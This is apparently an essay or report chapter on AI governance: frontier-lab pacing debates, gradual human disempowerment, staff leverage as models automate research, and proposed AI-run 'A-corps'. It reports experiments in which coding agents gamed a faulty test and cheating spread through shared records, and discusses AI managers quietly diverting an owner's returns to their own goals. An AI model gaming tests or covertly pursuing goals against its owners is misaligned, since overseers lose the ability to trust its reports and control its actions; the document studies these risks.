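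In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards both better safety and superintelligence at once, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still influence the others, though less strongly. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and keep its strategy, which Amodei says it has already done many times.

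The coalition behind the "not a safe AI company" statement similarly complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also cited the promise the company dropped in February. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a promise, but a rival or a government cannot plan around a decision that Anthropic is free to reverse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about both companies in September, when he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

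### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks considers the campaign for pacing an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that burden their competitors. Some of Amodei's proposals fit this suspicion. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators, for example, would cost a small developer proportionally more than Anthropic. His support for chip controls similarly fits Global Times' theory about American dominance.

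Other proposals do not. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further. He also opposes weakening the rules that make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally prefer a single, lenient national law and some immunity from lawsuits. The proposed waiting period would restrict the developers with the most capable models, including Anthropic. But it would also bind OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose ground to them. It would be more convincing if Anthropic kept supporting a law that was about to hurt it more than its rivals.

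### A slowdown without China

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

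According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that there are other ways to restrain China, such as chip controls, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But in September Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, and in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

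Chinese companies might slow down somewhat without any agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. This is the situation in which Birch reaches a milestone early only by copying Alder. It would give the United States more time than a comparison of today's models suggests, but nobody knows how much more.

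### What the leaders could and could not do

Acting alone, Altman and Amodei could cancel a release, postpone a training run, move staff to safety work and let evaluators in. Investors did not prevent any of this, and in Anthropic's case they bid up the shares. But the announced delays all lasted weeks, less than the few months that typically separate the leading American companies. The leaders may have thought a few weeks was enough, or been unwilling to let a rival get ahead. Both reasons probably played a part, since Amodei said openly that he was weighing safety against speed.

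A delay of a year or more would need the other leading developers to join. Their chief executives could express support for one within nine hours, but turning that support into a limit requires an agreed way to measure progress, inspectors all sides trust, and a government willing to make the arrangement legal. Even together, the executives could not make Congress pass a law or decide what Chinese developers would do.

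The staff had less control than their bosses but still had some influence. Their statement gave the leaders a common vocabulary, and the risk of losing researchers gave OpenAI a reason to take safety seriously. The staff did not coordinate a refusal to work on more capable models, so there is no evidence from 2026 of what that would achieve.

Anthropic has said it will extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its safety work. If it does so while OpenAI or Google releases a better model, it will accept a competitive disadvantage that none of the 2026 pauses clearly imposed.

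## Do people keep control of institutions whose work AI does?

Staff had some influence over the slowdowns of 2026 because AI companies still needed them. Governments similarly depend on taxpayers and officials, and businesses depend on workers and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, people could lose influence over institutions even if every AI follows its instructions and nobody tries to seize power.

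### What institutions need from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though not always or fairly. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. The rest happens because institutions need people to function. For example, companies pay wages to get work done, and workers spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour.

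| | What it needs from people | What people get in return | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and custom | Wages, and products they want | Companies buy computing instead of labour, and people have less to spend |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and willing obedience | Schools, rights and a say in government | Taxes come from AI profits, and software does the policing |
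| Culture | Believers who pass ideas on | Some protection from ideas that ruin their believers | AI systems spread ideas without human believers |

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI that can do nearly all mental work would leave workers few other tasks to move to. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Leaders could hand more and more work to AI without wanting the overall result.

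Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. A government that hardly needs to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But even a dictator with oil needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse an order, whereas AI that works as its owner intends would not.

In the last steps of the argument, people's loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI, and weaker limits raise their profits further. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank, but AI-run businesses could eventually outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

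### Owners, voters and protesters

One objection is that people would still own the companies and could have AI spend the profits on what they wanted. Paul Christiano raised the same objection to Critch's story of runaway competition. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise it. Ownership also helps only those who own something, and it depends on a state that enforces property rights.

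Voters could make the state tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because citizens who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This may be too pessimistic, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and rich countries support pensioners who no longer work. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers. Workers also have reasons to support pensions, because they have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. Neither case shows how a government would treat a population it did not need at all.

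People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react early to what they believe AI will do, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. Fear of losing work could produce strikes, new political parties or bans while AI still needs human help.

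Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect AI surveillance to weaken it and competitors to overtake anyone who holds back on AI. The two views are compatible if the outcome depends on when people resist. A general strike loses much of its power once the economy no longer needs workers, so resistance that waits until most people have lost their jobs may come too late.

### A new agent or a new kind of market?

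In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that people have already handed much of their power to artificial agents, namely states and companies. He builds on Hobbes, who called the state an artificial man. People built states and companies to be stronger and longer-lived than any individual and let them make many of the most important decisions. The results included great wealth and world wars. But states and companies have always had people inside them who could object or refuse, and combining these institutions with AI could remove that check.

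In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to treat them as agents. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and leaves out most of the detail. A language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly learning from thousands of earlier applicants.

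Part of this view is out of date. Farrell and colleagues said that making models larger would not turn them into agents, but models now carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and change their approach when a test fails. The comparison with markets still holds, because something can be both an agent and a social technology, as a company arguably is. It also has a practical lesson, since print gained editors and libel laws, and banking gained deposit insurance, only because people worked hard to establish them.

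*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It points out that AI already screens job applicants and decides on loans with little human involvement. But a bank can replace loan software it dislikes, so the bank still seems to hold the power. That would change if no one at the bank could still do the work or judge whether the software did it well.

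### Staff leverage when models do the research

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company could not work without the staff who threatened to leave. Models now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Tadepalli's formula, in which research speed is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is computing power, gives a rough estimate of how this affects a walkout. Suppose computing power stays the same. If people supply all the labour and nine-tenths of them leave, research continues at 28% of its former speed. If AI already supplies 80% of the labour, the same walkout removes only 18% of the total, and research continues at 90% of its former speed.

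This calculation assumes that AI can replace people in every part of the work. If it can't, the remaining experts may have more leverage than before. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise while people do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much alignment research AI can do without people. In this Anthropic project, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to rid small open models of ten known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.

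A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. Each score was the improvement from training as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect result. The program took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that made no improvement on one test got zero overall. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $128, at $4 an hour each and not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's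 time cost $1,200.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. More important for staff leverage, Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

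All of these agents had a score to improve, whereas researchers often have to choose a question before anyone knows how to measure success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A reader on LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable had done little reasoning, so the test may underrate both.

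Two other tests found weak judgement in AI models. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank small experiments, and a separate program then attempted all 415. AI reviewers judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but there was no clear evidence that running a model's top choice was better than running the first experiment it wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published the following year. The models found the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that researchers took.

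For now, a developer can use AI to replace people who run well-defined experiments more easily than it can replace those who decide what to study and how to measure it. The second group is small. Thirty people can agree on a demand more easily than 700, but a company can also win them over more easily with money or promises. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice something wrong and tell the public. Models might sometimes refuse to do harmful work, but the company that trains them strongly influences when they refuse.

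### Habits that spread between AI agents

A manager who has tested one agent may still be surprised by what a hundred of them do together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

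Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

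These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A human workforce usually includes some people who would join in and some who would object, but if a company's agents are all copies of one model, nearly all of them may cheat or none may, depending on which model the company chooses.

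Groups of AI agents can therefore have tendencies that their members do not show alone. A tendency is weaker than a goal. In Vaid's networks, nothing acted to keep the cheating going, and when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But anyone who wants to control an AI workforce still has to design and test the whole organisation, including what its records show and whether its agents warn one another about faults.

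### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for such a workforce, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It is meant to address cases where dozens of short-lived agents from several developers work on a task, one of them breaks the law, and a court may be unable to find out which one did it, or for whom.

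An A-corp would have a registered human owner, its own property and a digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could grant other agents limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with these permissions as the company's act. Victims could sue the A-corp, and a court could take its money and with it the computing power its agents need to run. This threat should deter the agents from causing harm, whether or not they care about the law.

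Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop consistent goals. A manager that gave broad powers to agents with different goals would soon see them spend the company's money on those goals, so it has a reason to share power only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close. An A-corp might be a more convincing group agent than today's developers, whose departments often have different goals. But Arbel and colleagues say its goals would generally match those of its top AI managers, which may differ from the owner's.

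The owner could respond by taking the money out and closing the company. Suppose an A-corp could earn its owner 10% a year, and the owner's best alternative pays 6%. The manager can then spend up to four percentage points of that return on its own goals before the owner would do better to leave. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might willingly let good managers use some assets this way, as a kind of salary. But the owner has to know that 10% was possible. If similar models ran every company and all kept back the same amount, 6% would look like a normal return.

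Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that AI will earn a large share of income in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical sectors or let them grow only if they had proved trustworthy. These measures rely on governments that still answer to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will continue to do so. Voters would have a better chance of getting such limits if they demanded them before AI-run companies paid most of the taxes.
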